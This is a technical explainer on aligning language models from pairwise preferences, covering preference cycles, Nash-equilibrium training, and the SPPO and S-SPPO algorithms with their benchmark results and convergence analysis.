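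Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that no set of scores can reproduce the majority's choice in every pair if those choices form a cycle. In a simulation, they divided populations at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the populations had a cycle. They also prove that if at least three labelers each rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. The same is true if better responses tend to rank higher, as long as the weights that express quality stay within fixed bounds.

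The theorem by Liu and colleagues is weaker evidence than it may seem for their conclusion that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences. It describes an assumed population, and a single cycle anywhere among the responses is enough to satisfy it. In the weighted version, the chance that a random labeler prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the weights differ, a large enough panel would therefore agree with a single set of scores. Cycles become almost certain only because the panel stays the same size while the number of responses grows.

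Researchers have measured cycles in the preferences of language models, which often replace human judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent in 10.8% of tested cases, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that pooling a model's answers can create cycles when the model switches between several consistent orderings, much as pooling different people's answers does. None of these studies measured how often an individual person's choices between responses to the same prompt form cycles, so it remains unclear how much a single score loses in practice.

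### The preference game

Without scores, what should a policy maximize? Munos and colleagues let two policies compete. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is its win rate:

P(π beats π′) = average of P(y beats y′) over responses y from π and y′ from π′.

A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Equivalently, it is a policy with the highest possible win rate against whichever opponent beats it most often. It is also called a von Neumann winner or minimax winner. At least one always exists if policies can choose between responses at random.

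In the 90% cycle, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. A wins 50% of the time against itself, 90% against B and 10% against C, so it averages 50% against this mixture. The same average holds for B and C, so no opponent can beat the mixture more than half the time. A policy that always answers A loses to C 90% of the time.

The equilibrium need not give every response the same probability. If A still beats B 90% of the time, but B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time, the equilibrium gives A and B a probability of one sixth each and C two thirds. C gets the largest share even though A has the best average record against the other two. Only B beats C more than half the time, and answering B is risky because it loses to A 90% of the time.

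*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows why one model can play both sides of the game by training against itself. The game is symmetric, so two players that start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule remain identical.

The learning rule must have low regret, meaning that no fixed policy would have done much better against the same sequence of opponents. In self-play, those opponents are the policy's own successive versions, and each version wins exactly half the time against itself. A fixed policy can therefore win only slightly more than half the time on average against them. The same limit applies against a mixture that picks one of these versions at random, so the mixture is close to an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the final policy is.

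### What IPO, Nash-MD and SPO optimize

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the score with a win rate but keeps the opponent fixed. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that under Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the average log-odds of winning, log[p/(1 − p)]. On this scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. If one response always wins, its log-odds are infinite, so no KL penalty, however strong, can keep the policy close to the reference model.

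IPO maximizes the probability itself:

J_IPO(π) = P(π beats μ) − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has an effect. As in RLHF, the exact solution is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential, here exp(win rate against μ / β). Developers can reach it without reinforcement learning by minimizing

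L_IPO = average over pairs of [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l − 1/(2β)]².

With β = 0.1, each label in IPO pulls the preferred response's log-ratio towards being 5 higher than the other's. If 88% of labels favor one response, the other 12% pull the gap towards −5, and the best gap for that pair alone is 3.8. IPO doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, but its solution still ranks each response by a single number, its win rate against μ.

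Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, seeks an equilibrium of the preference game with a KL penalty on both players. (MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimization technique.) In each round, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

where η is the step size. The new policy multiplies each probability under this mixture by exp(η × win rate against the mixture) and rescales the results. The opponent thus improves along with the policy, but always retains something of the reference policy.

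In Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, SPO, the policy writes several responses, a preference model compares every pair, and each response's reward is its average win rate against the others. The objective uses no reference policy. If a policy facing the 90% cycle writes A twice and B and C once each, C gets a reward of 0.63, each A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.37. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes C more likely. Once C becomes common, B's reward rises because it wins more often. SPO and SPPO both stand for "self-play preference optimization" and both use win rates, but SPPO fits log-ratios to them.

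The following table gives the exact target of each method for the 90% cycle, with β = 0.1 for methods that have a penalty. The reference policy assigns the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the dataset for IPO consists of responses sampled from this policy.

| Method | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with equal scores | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 58% |
| IPO | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 70% |
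| Nash-MD | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 55% |
| SPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |

IPO's policy beats the reference policy 54% of the time, as intended, but a new opponent can beat it more easily than it could beat the reference policy. Online IPO removes this weakness by generating new pairs from the current policy, which turns IPO into self-play. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls online IPO equivalent to Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues describe it more narrowly as a special case of Nash-MD in which the opponent is the current policy alone. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also equates online IPO with a simple form of self-play.

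Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on text summarization, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. A Nash-MD model whose opponent mixed in the reference policy with a weight of 0.125 beat the model trained by pure self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF model 60% of the time. Pure self-play was about even with RLHF. A model trained only against the fixed SFT model lost to RLHF 85% of the time, which supports training against an opponent that improves. The group warns against using these results to rank Nash learning and RLHF, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality and the group did not tune the methods carefully.

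Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not language models. SPO needed fewer samples than methods with a reward model, even when a single reward explained all the preferences. When the preferences contained cycles, the reward-model approach always settled on a deterministic policy, while SPO found the minimax winner.

### Is the equilibrium the right goal?

If one response beats every other in majority preference, it is called the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium always gives it. With a cycle there may be no such winner, but there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. If a fourth response, D, is added to the 90% cycle and loses to A, B and C, the Smith set is still A, B and C, and the equilibrium never gives D.

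These properties don't depend on measuring preferences precisely. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win probability t in the game with a general payoff Ψ(t). The equilibrium finds every Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

So a preference model that estimates 55% where the truth is 90% still leads to the right winner. For payoffs continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium always stays inside the Smith set if and only if Ψ also satisfies Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). In practice, a preference model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair must sum to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. Averaging the model's judgements over both orders is a simple way to enforce it.

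Another argument for the equilibrium is that it has a better worst-case guarantee on people's average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a trained policy delivers. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, while RLHF's is worse, and exponentially worse when the policy must stay near a reference. These results don't show how large the difference would be for a typical population.

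### The case for a single score

A majority winner isn't always the best answer. Liu and colleagues give an example with five labelers and three responses. Two labelers rank the responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C wins each of its comparisons by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always outputs C. A reward model would score A highest, since A's average rank is 1.6 and C's is 1.8. Liu and colleagues see this as a weakness of RLHF, but two of the five labelers rank C last and none rank A last, so a developer who wants to avoid bad answers could reasonably prefer A.

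The equilibrium also does not necessarily satisfy more people when preferences form a cycle. In the Condorcet population, each response is the favorite of one third of readers and the last choice of another third. Always answering A therefore pleases as many people as mixing the three. The mixture spreads disappointment more evenly and prevents any rival policy from winning a majority, but these advantages matter less to someone who asks a question once and receives one answer.

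Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also more stable. When a population is almost evenly split around a cycle, a tiny shift in its makeup can change which response scores highest, while the equilibrium changes only slightly. However, their comparison leaves out RLHF's KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference when scores are nearly equal, so the RLHF policy changes smoothly too.

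Scores also have practical advantages. Ranking 64 responses takes 64 evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who propose an alternative to scores, observe that reward models tend to underfit preferences that look certain in a small dataset. This underfitting keeps the scores finite and the final policy closer to the reference, a protection that DPO lacks.

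### Can one policy serve people who disagree?

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the equilibrium always produces the majority's choice, and RLHF does the same if its KL penalty is weak enough. *Preference matching* instead gives each response a probability proportional to exp(score). If A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while the equilibrium would always produce C.

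Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff can't produce this result in general. They assume that the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, which is the information comparisons provide. No such payoff makes the target policy the unique equilibrium in every case. The theorem applies to games without a KL penalty, so it doesn't rule out preference matching in practice. For example, with Bradley–Terry preferences, log-odds as the payoff, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty is exactly the matching policy.

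Another approach is to show people several responses and let them choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a user would prefer at least one of k responses to a single response from any rival policy. The best win rate a policy can guarantee for every population is k/(k + 1), which is one half for one response, two thirds for two and nine tenths for nine.

The ordinary equilibrium policy is optimal for one response, but further samples from it may add nothing. In the population split 51 to 49, two samples from it would both be the majority's choice. A policy that chose evenly between the two responses would include the minority's favorite in three quarters of pairs. Cai and Zheng prove that a single policy can reach the optimal rate by sampling k times independently, if it is a symmetric equilibrium of a game with k + 1 players. Each player's payoff is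 the probability that its response beats all the others at once, which rewards a policy for serving people whom the other responses leave unsatisfied. The drawback is that users have to read several answers, or another model has to predict which one they would choose.

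## How does SPPO work, and what did its experiments find?

SPO, the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, updates the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is hard to run stably on a large language model. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the same game but turn the update into a regression. They calculate how much the log-probability of each response should change and fit the model to those values. The two groups worked independently, and Wu and colleagues chose the abbreviation SPPO to distinguish their method from SPO.

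### From win rates to a squared loss

SPPO starts from *multiplicative weights*, an algorithm for repeated games that Freund and Schapire analysed in the 1990s. In each round, the current policy π_t is its own opponent. The next policy multiplies the probability of every response by an exponential of its win rate and rescales the results:

π_next(y|x) = π_t(y|x) × exp(η × P(y beats π_t)) / Z(x),

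where η is the step size and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, π_t as the reference policy and 1/η in place of β.

For the 90% cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, one round with η = 1 looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Win rate against it | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
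| exp(win rate) | 1.72 | 1.46 | 1.79 |
| Next policy | 0.519 | 0.265 | 0.216 |

C gains the most in proportion to its starting probability, because it usually beats A, the most common response. The sum Z is 1.654, and its logarithm is 0.503.

Taking logarithms of the update gives a target for the log-ratio of each response:

log [π_next(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] = η × P(y beats π_t) − log Z(x).

DPO and IPO get rid of log Z by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO keeps the equation for a single response and penalizes the squared difference between its two sides. That requires a value for log Z, which would take extra samples and comparisons to estimate, so Wu and colleagues replace it with η/2. The loss becomes

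L_SPPO = average over y from π_t of {log [π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − η × (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2)}².

A response should become more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half the time. In the example, the targets are 0.04, −0.12 and 0.08. Each is 0.003 too high, so no policy can meet all three exactly, but the error is tiny.

A policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, so log Z is never below η/2 and is close to it when η is small. Wu and colleagues justify the η/2 approximation differently. They imagine an unlimited number of responses whose pairwise results are coin flips, so every response wins about half the time. If the responses have a strict order instead, their win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z equals log[(e^η − 1)/η]. This is 0.54 for η = 1, but for η = 1,000, the value used in the experiments, it is 993, almost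 twice η/2.

The group also proves a convergence theorem for the version with the true log Z. If every update is exact and η is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, the best opponent's remaining advantage also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem applies to the average iterate, a mixture of all the policies in the run, not to the last policy.

### The algorithm as run

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that had already been through post-training. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, without the responses, and used a different third of them in each of three rounds. A round has five steps:

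1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them with one another. It turns two responses into a relative score s, and σ(s) is the probability that the first is better. Nothing forces these scores to be consistent, so PairRM can represent cycles.
3. The software averages each response's results against all five, including itself. A response ties with itself, so the highest possible win rate is (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9 and the lowest is 0.1.
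4. The software keeps the responses with the best and worst average scores and discards the other three.
5. The policy trains on these two responses with the squared loss. The result becomes the next round's opponent and reference policy.

The fourth step differs from the derivation, in which the loss averages over all of the policy's responses. The group discarded the middle responses to make the comparison with iterative DPO fair, since iterative DPO trains on pairs.

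SPPO uses PairRM, a model trained on human preference data, to judge the new responses. It uses no labels for them from humans or a stronger model.

### Comparison with the DPO and IPO losses

For a pair with a clear winner, let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η and b the loser's. The three losses are then

DPO: −log σ(a − b)

IPO: (a − b − 1)²

SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

| a (winner) | b (loser) | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
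|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.31 | 0 | 4.5 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 1 | 8.5 |

In the third row, the winner has become less likely, but the gap is the same as in the second row. DPO and IPO therefore give both rows the same loss. SPPO penalizes the third row heavily because it sets a separate target for each response. Wu and colleagues consider this especially important when there is only one pair per prompt, since nothing else in the data then stops the winner's probability from falling. In theory, SPPO thus solves likelihood displacement, but whether it does in practice depends on how large a and b become during training.

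### SPPO as a policy gradient

The squared loss also has a reading that needs no game theory. To improve the RLHF objective, a policy gradient method moves the parameters in the direction

average over y from π of [r(x, y) − β × log-ratio − baseline] × ∇ log π(y|x).

The baseline is a number that doesn't depend on the response. It reduces noise without changing the average direction. Differentiating the square of the bracket for a sampled response gives the same expression, up to a constant factor. When the reward is the win rate, β = 1/η and the baseline is 1/2, the square is the SPPO loss.

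SPPO is therefore close to REINFORCE with a win rate as its reward, and it needs neither a value network nor clipping. The two methods match exactly only if the responses come from the policy being updated. SPPO instead samples its responses once, at the start of each round, which is why Wu and colleagues call it "semi-online". It also lacks PPO's probability ratio, which would correct for changes in the policy since the responses were sampled.

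In this reading, η/2 no longer has to approximate log Z well. One half is a natural baseline because it is the policy's average reward against itself. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with SPPO, also uses this constant as a baseline.

Wu and colleagues also connect the loss to individual tokens. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and the loss sets a target only for the sum. But if every possible response meets its target, every token must also have the right probability, as if a perfect value network had assigned the credit. Training with two responses per prompt is far from this ideal, and the loss gives little information about which tokens made a response win.

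### Does training follow the theory?

With η = 1,000, a win rate of 0.9 sets a target log-ratio of 400, so the response should become e⁴⁰⁰ times more likely. Often no policy can reach this target. For example, a response of 500 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7 per token has a log-probability of −178, so even a policy that always gave this response would only reach a log-ratio of 178.

The gradient shows what happens instead. For each response, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

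[η × (win rate − 1/2) − log-ratio] × ∇ log π(y|x).

At the start of a round the log-ratio is zero, and for a win rate of 0.9 the bracket is 400. If the log-ratio climbs to 10, the bracket falls to 390, so the term meant to stop training at the target has weakened the push by only 2.5%. In practice, SPPO raises or lowers each log-probability with a nearly constant force, proportional to the win rate minus one half, until the developers stop training.

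The training details fit this description. The group planned 18 passes over each round's data but got the best results by stopping after the first. If the loss had brought the policy to a useful target, stopping so early shouldn't have mattered. That single pass over 20,000 prompts, in batches of 64, took only about 310 updates. The learning rate was also still rising when training stopped, because the warm-up was set to last a tenth of the planned 18 passes, or 1.8 passes.

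Changing the targets had little effect on the final score. In one test, the researchers estimated win rates from only the best and worst responses, which capped the win rate at 0.75 and lowered the largest target from 400 to 250. After three rounds, the model scored 28.26% on the main benchmark, compared with 28.53% for the standard version. In another test, lowering η to 100 reduced the largest target to 40. The model had a similar win rate but a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. With smaller targets, the log-ratio term has more chance to slow the policy's change, although a smaller gradient could have the same effect.

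A nearly constant push can damage the model. Unlikelihood training also lacks DPO's fading weight, and it produced the model that kept repeating one word. SPPO presumably avoids this by using a low learning rate, short rounds and newly generated responses.

The large η also weakens SPPO's protection against likelihood displacement. Suppose the winner's log-ratio falls to −30, which makes the winner e³⁰ times less likely. Dividing by 1,000 gives a = −0.03, so the loss pushes the winner up only slightly harder, with a force of 0.53 instead of 0.50. When a and b are both near zero, the DPO, IPO and SPPO losses all push in the same direction for a pair with a clear winner. SPPO still differs by using graded win rates, which give close contests a weaker push.

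The approximation of log Z is also inaccurate in the cyclic example with η = 1,000, where log Z is 578 rather than 500. The true targets for A, B and C are −38, −198 and 1.6, while the approximate ones are 40, −120 and 80, so A's approximate target has the wrong sign. Yet the approximation may be more useful than the exact value. An exact update would make the policy answer C almost every time, and the next would make it answer B. The approximate update pushes up the probabilities of both A and C, which each win more than half the time.

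The convergence theorem also gives no useful guarantee at this step size. With η = 1,000, the inequality behind it guarantees only that the mixture's win rate against any opponent is at least about 0.05% minus a further term. The evidence for SPPO therefore has to come from the experiments alone.

### The length-controlled win rate

Wu and colleagues' main benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model answers 805 instructions and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The plain win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer.

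Such a judge tends to favor long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this preference is easy to exploit. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition, but its score fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

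P(model preferred) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term).

Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and tanh flattens the curve so that each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length influenced the judge for this model. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted preference over all instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*. For example, if the other two terms sum to −1 and length adds 0.5, the predicted preference is 38% with the length term and 27% without it.

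With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

A developer can still change a model's length-controlled win rate by asking it for longer or shorter answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the rate for one model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct varied from 23% to 29% as the requested length changed. Differences of a few points between training methods may therefore partly reflect answer length.

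### AlpacaEval results

Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with their own iterative versions of DPO and IPO, which used the same prompts and preference model, with fresh responses each round. They also tested a public model from the company Snorkel AI, trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of iterative DPO. Scores are percentages after rounds 1, 2 and 3, and lengths are in characters.

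| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1676 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.81 / 24.23 / 22.30 | 20.44 / 24.46 / 23.39 | 1723 / 2028 / 2189 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.78 / 21.08 / 20.06 | 20.77 / 23.38 / 22.47 | 1693 / 2660 / 2760 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO, final model | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2736 |
| SPPO | 24.79 / 26.89 / 28.53 | 23.51 / 27.62 / 31.02 | 1855 / 2019 / 2163 |
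| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1899 |
| SPPO from Llama-3 | 31.73 / 35.15 / 38.77 | 31.74 / 35.98 / 39.85 | 1962 / 2021 / 2066 |

SPPO improved both models in every round, with total gains of 11.4 points for Mistral and 15.9 for Llama-3 after controlling for length. It used a judge far smaller than the models it trained. Responses grew 29% longer for Mistral but only 9% longer for Llama-3, so length explains little of the Llama-3 result.

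The evidence that SPPO beats DPO is weaker. SPPO's final score is 4.3 points above the best round of Wu and colleagues' own DPO, but only 2.1 above Snorkel's DPO. The two DPO implementations differed by 2.2 points, as much as the gap between SPPO and the better one. On the plain win rate, SPPO led Snorkel's model by just 0.8 points, and a win rate near 30% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The group had no DPO or IPO runs starting from Llama-3, where SPPO's gains were largest.

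PairRM can also improve a model's results without training, by picking the best of 16 responses. This raised the original Mistral model's score to 22.45%, which SPPO exceeded after one round. The same selection added 3.6 points to the final SPPO model's score. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that training had not over-optimized against PairRM. The gain shows that PairRM's choices among the final model's responses still matched the preferences of the benchmark's judge, but it doesn't show that further training would have helped.

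### Other benchmarks

On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, SPPO raised Mistral's score from 12.6 to 18.7, 20.4 and then 23.3 over three rounds, compared with 20.7 for Snorkel's model. On MT-Bench, Mistral's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round, then rose to 7.49 and 7.59. Wu and colleagues say they are not certain why. The final gain of 0.08 is small for a test with 80 questions, and Snorkel's model scored 7.58. Wu and colleagues' own DPO runs scored between 7.02 and 7.09.

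The Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks can show whether preference training damages other abilities. With SPPO, Mistral's average score rose from 65.74 to 66.67 in the first round and 66.75 in the second, then fell to 66.40 in the third. DPO left Mistral with an average of 64.52 and lowered its GSM8K score from 41.93 to 32.30, while SPPO's final GSM8K score was 42.68. Llama-3's average rose in all three rounds of SPPO, from 68.37 to 70.29, though TruthfulQA accounts for more than half of that gain.

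The group also used PairRM to compare the models with one another, which is the most direct test of the training objective because SPPO trains a model to win these comparisons. SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds, but IPO won 55.2% of the time in the third. The final SPPO model is therefore not at an equilibrium under PairRM's preferences. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. This is plausible, since IPO's responses were 28% longer. If so, SPPO's advantage on AlpacaEval comes partly from fitting PairRM's preferences less closely.

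These comparisons contain no cycle, although cyclic preferences were the reason for abandoning scores. The eleven models form a strict ranking, from IPO's third round at the top to the original Mistral model at the bottom. A single score per model also predicts some results fairly well. IPO's third round beat SPPO's first 71.9% of the time, and SPPO's first beat the original model 65.1% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, IPO's third round should then beat the original model 83% of the time, and it did so 81% of the time. Averaging over many prompts can hide cycles within a single prompt, so the ranking doesn't show that PairRM's preferences are consistent. But the experiments offer no evidence that SPPO worked because it handles cycles.

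### Longer runs and a fixed anchor

Like SPIN, SPPO does not constrain its final model to stay close to the first one. Tang and colleagues extended the Mistral run to nine rounds. The third round was the best, at 29.17% after length control, and later rounds were worse. They suspect over-optimization, because PairRM is small and may be inaccurate on responses unlike those it was trained on.

They then added a penalty to the SPPO loss for moving away from the original model. The best version for Mistral penalized both directions of the KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). It scored slightly below SPPO in the first round, at 23.16%, but reached 35.44% in the third. With a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) alone, Llama-3-8B improved from 38.77% to 43.66%, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 50.54% to 51.83%.

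The penalty also made the responses more varied. Tang and colleagues measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt overlapped. The overlap rose slightly during SPPO training, from 0.751 to 0.758, but fell to 0.714 with the combined penalty. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they tuned the penalty's type and strength for each model but ran SPPO with its default settings. Still, the gain of nearly seven points on Mistral is larger than SPPO's lead over either version of DPO.

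### S-SPPO: less weight on near-identical responses

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) identified another weakness. When two responses say almost the same thing, a good judge should give each a win probability close to 50%. PairRM often gives one of them a much higher probability, and SPPO trains on that result as if the difference mattered.

S-SPPO measures the similarity S of the two responses with a separate text encoder, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrinks the win rate towards one half:

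corrected win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) × (win rate − 1/2).

If a response wins 90% of the time but has a similarity of 0.95 to its rival, its corrected win rate is 52%. At η = 1,000, the correction lowers its target log-ratio from 400 to 20. Training rarely gets near such targets, so the correction mainly gives ambiguous pairs less weight. Razin and colleagues did something comparable for DPO by discarding pairs with similar internal representations.

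The correction never changes which response wins a pair. The two probabilities in a pair still sum to 1, so the theory of the preference game still applies. When preferences form a cycle, however, shrinking some more than others can change the equilibrium. A second part of the method adds a penalty when the model's internal representations of the winner and loser are similar, which is meant to keep the model from losing the ability to tell responses apart.

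Chen, Zhu and colleagues kept SPPO's prompts, preference model and three rounds. They scored the final models with the AlpacaEval judge that Wu and colleagues had used and with a newer version:

| Starting model | Judge | SPPO, length-controlled | S-SPPO, length-controlled | SPPO, plain | S-SPPO, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 28.53 | 30.84 | 31.02 | 35.09 |
| Mistral-7B | Newer | 34.90 | 36.13 | 39.46 | 40.26 |
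| Llama-3-8B | Original | 38.77 | 40.95 | 39.85 | 46.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | Newer | 44.79 | 47.46 | 46.84 | 52.19 |

S-SPPO led in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.7 points after controlling for length. Its lead was larger in three of them when measured by plain win rate, probably in part because its responses were longer. For Llama-3 they averaged 2,287 characters, compared with 2,066 for SPPO in the original evaluation. With the newer judge, Llama-3 scored 46.16% with only the corrected win rates and 45.20% with only the representation penalty, so the corrected win rates contribute more. The extra computation is negligible, and a round still took about 66 minutes on eight H100 processors.

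The paper also describes SPPO as unstable, but its evidence for this claim is weaker. On Arena-Hard, SPPO's score for Llama-3 went from 31.0 to 30.1 and then 29.8 over the three rounds, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues call a "severe performance collapse". With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, so a drop of 1.2 could easily be due to chance. S-SPPO's rise from 30.0 to 31.5 is also small enough to be due to chance. On MT-Bench, SPPO fell from 8.01 to 7.93, while S-SPPO rose from 8.03 to 8.22.

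A text encoder can miss important differences. For example, it represents two mathematical solutions that differ by one minus sign almost identically, although only one is correct. S-SPPO would then learn less from the pair, but it would not learn anything false. On GSM8K, it did no worse than SPPO, scoring 78.9% against 78.2% with Llama-3 and 44.2% against 44.0% with Mistral. Chen, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless limit their claims to general language tasks and suggest specialized encoders for advanced mathematics and code.

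## Does self-play reach the equilibrium it aims at?

SPPO aims for the equilibrium of the preference game, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Wu and colleagues proved convergence only for the average iterate, a mixture that picks one of the run's policies at random to answer each prompt. But they tested and released the last iterate, the single policy left after three rounds.

### Why the last policy circles

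SPPO's exact update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × win rate) and divides by Z. Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses of any fixed opponent q gives

KL(q‖π_next) = KL(q‖π_t) + log Z − η × P(q beats π_t).

In the 90% cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Let q be the equilibrium, which gives each response a probability of one third. Because q wins exactly half the time against any policy, each update changes the KL divergence by log Z − η/2.

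This change is never negative. Z is the average of exp(η × win rate) over the policy's own responses. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(η × average win rate), which is exp(η/2) because a policy wins half the time against itself. Z equals exp(η/2) only if all three responses win equally often, which happens only at the equilibrium. An exact update therefore moves any other policy that gives all three responses some probability further from the equilibrium. With η = 1 and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, log Z is 0.503 and the divergence rises from 0.070 to 0.073.

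Near the equilibrium, the divergence grows by about 5% per round at η = 1, and the policy takes about 28 rounds to circle the equilibrium once. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. At η = 1,000, the value used in the experiments, exact updates would make the policy give a single answer almost every time and stay with each answer a little longer than the last:

| After rounds | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7–10 | 11–15 | 16–21 |
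|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | C | B | A | C | B | A |

Each of these policies loses 90% of the time to some opponent.

This result depends on the preferences forming a cycle. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that response and wins more than half the time against any other policy. The last term in the equation then exceeds η/2, and with small enough steps the last policy converges to the equilibrium.

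### Why the average converges all the same

The same equation explains why the mixture improves. Adding it up over T rounds cancels every KL divergence except the first and the last, and the last can't be negative. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, log Z is at most η/2 + η²/8. Dividing by ηT gives

P(q beats the mixture) ≤ 1/2 + η/8 + KL(q‖π₁)/(ηT).

A small η makes the second term small, and enough rounds make the third small. The step size in the table is too large for the bound to be useful, but the effect still shows in the mixture of the 21 policies, which answers A 43% of the time, B 33% and C 24%. No opponent beats this mixture more than 54% of the time.

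For an opponent that always answers C, KL(q‖π₁) is 1.61. With the best choice of η, the bound is 53% after 1,000 rounds. After three rounds it is 102%, and a bound above 100% rules nothing out. Real responses are far less probable than C. For the 500-token response in the previous section, which has a log-probability of −178, it would take about 36,000 rounds for the bound to fall to 55%. This is a worst case, and training may do much better, but the theorem can't explain good results after three rounds.

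Deploying the mixture would also mean storing every policy from the run. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, give this storage requirement as a reason to look for methods whose last policy converges. Storing three policies would be practical, but a mixture of three has no useful guarantee.

### A pull toward a fixed reference

One remedy is to penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as Nash-MD does. In the cyclic example with η = 1, the plain update increases the policy's distance from the equilibrium, measured in log-probabilities, by about 3% per round. With β = 0.1, Nash-MD's mixing step shrinks differences in log-probability by a tenth, which outweighs the 3% growth, so the policy spirals inward.

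However, self-play with the penalty spirals toward the equilibrium of the penalized game, not the original one. With the usual reference policy, the best opponent beats this equilibrium 55% of the time, and more training doesn't lower that rate. A weaker penalty brings the two equilibria closer together but requires smaller steps.

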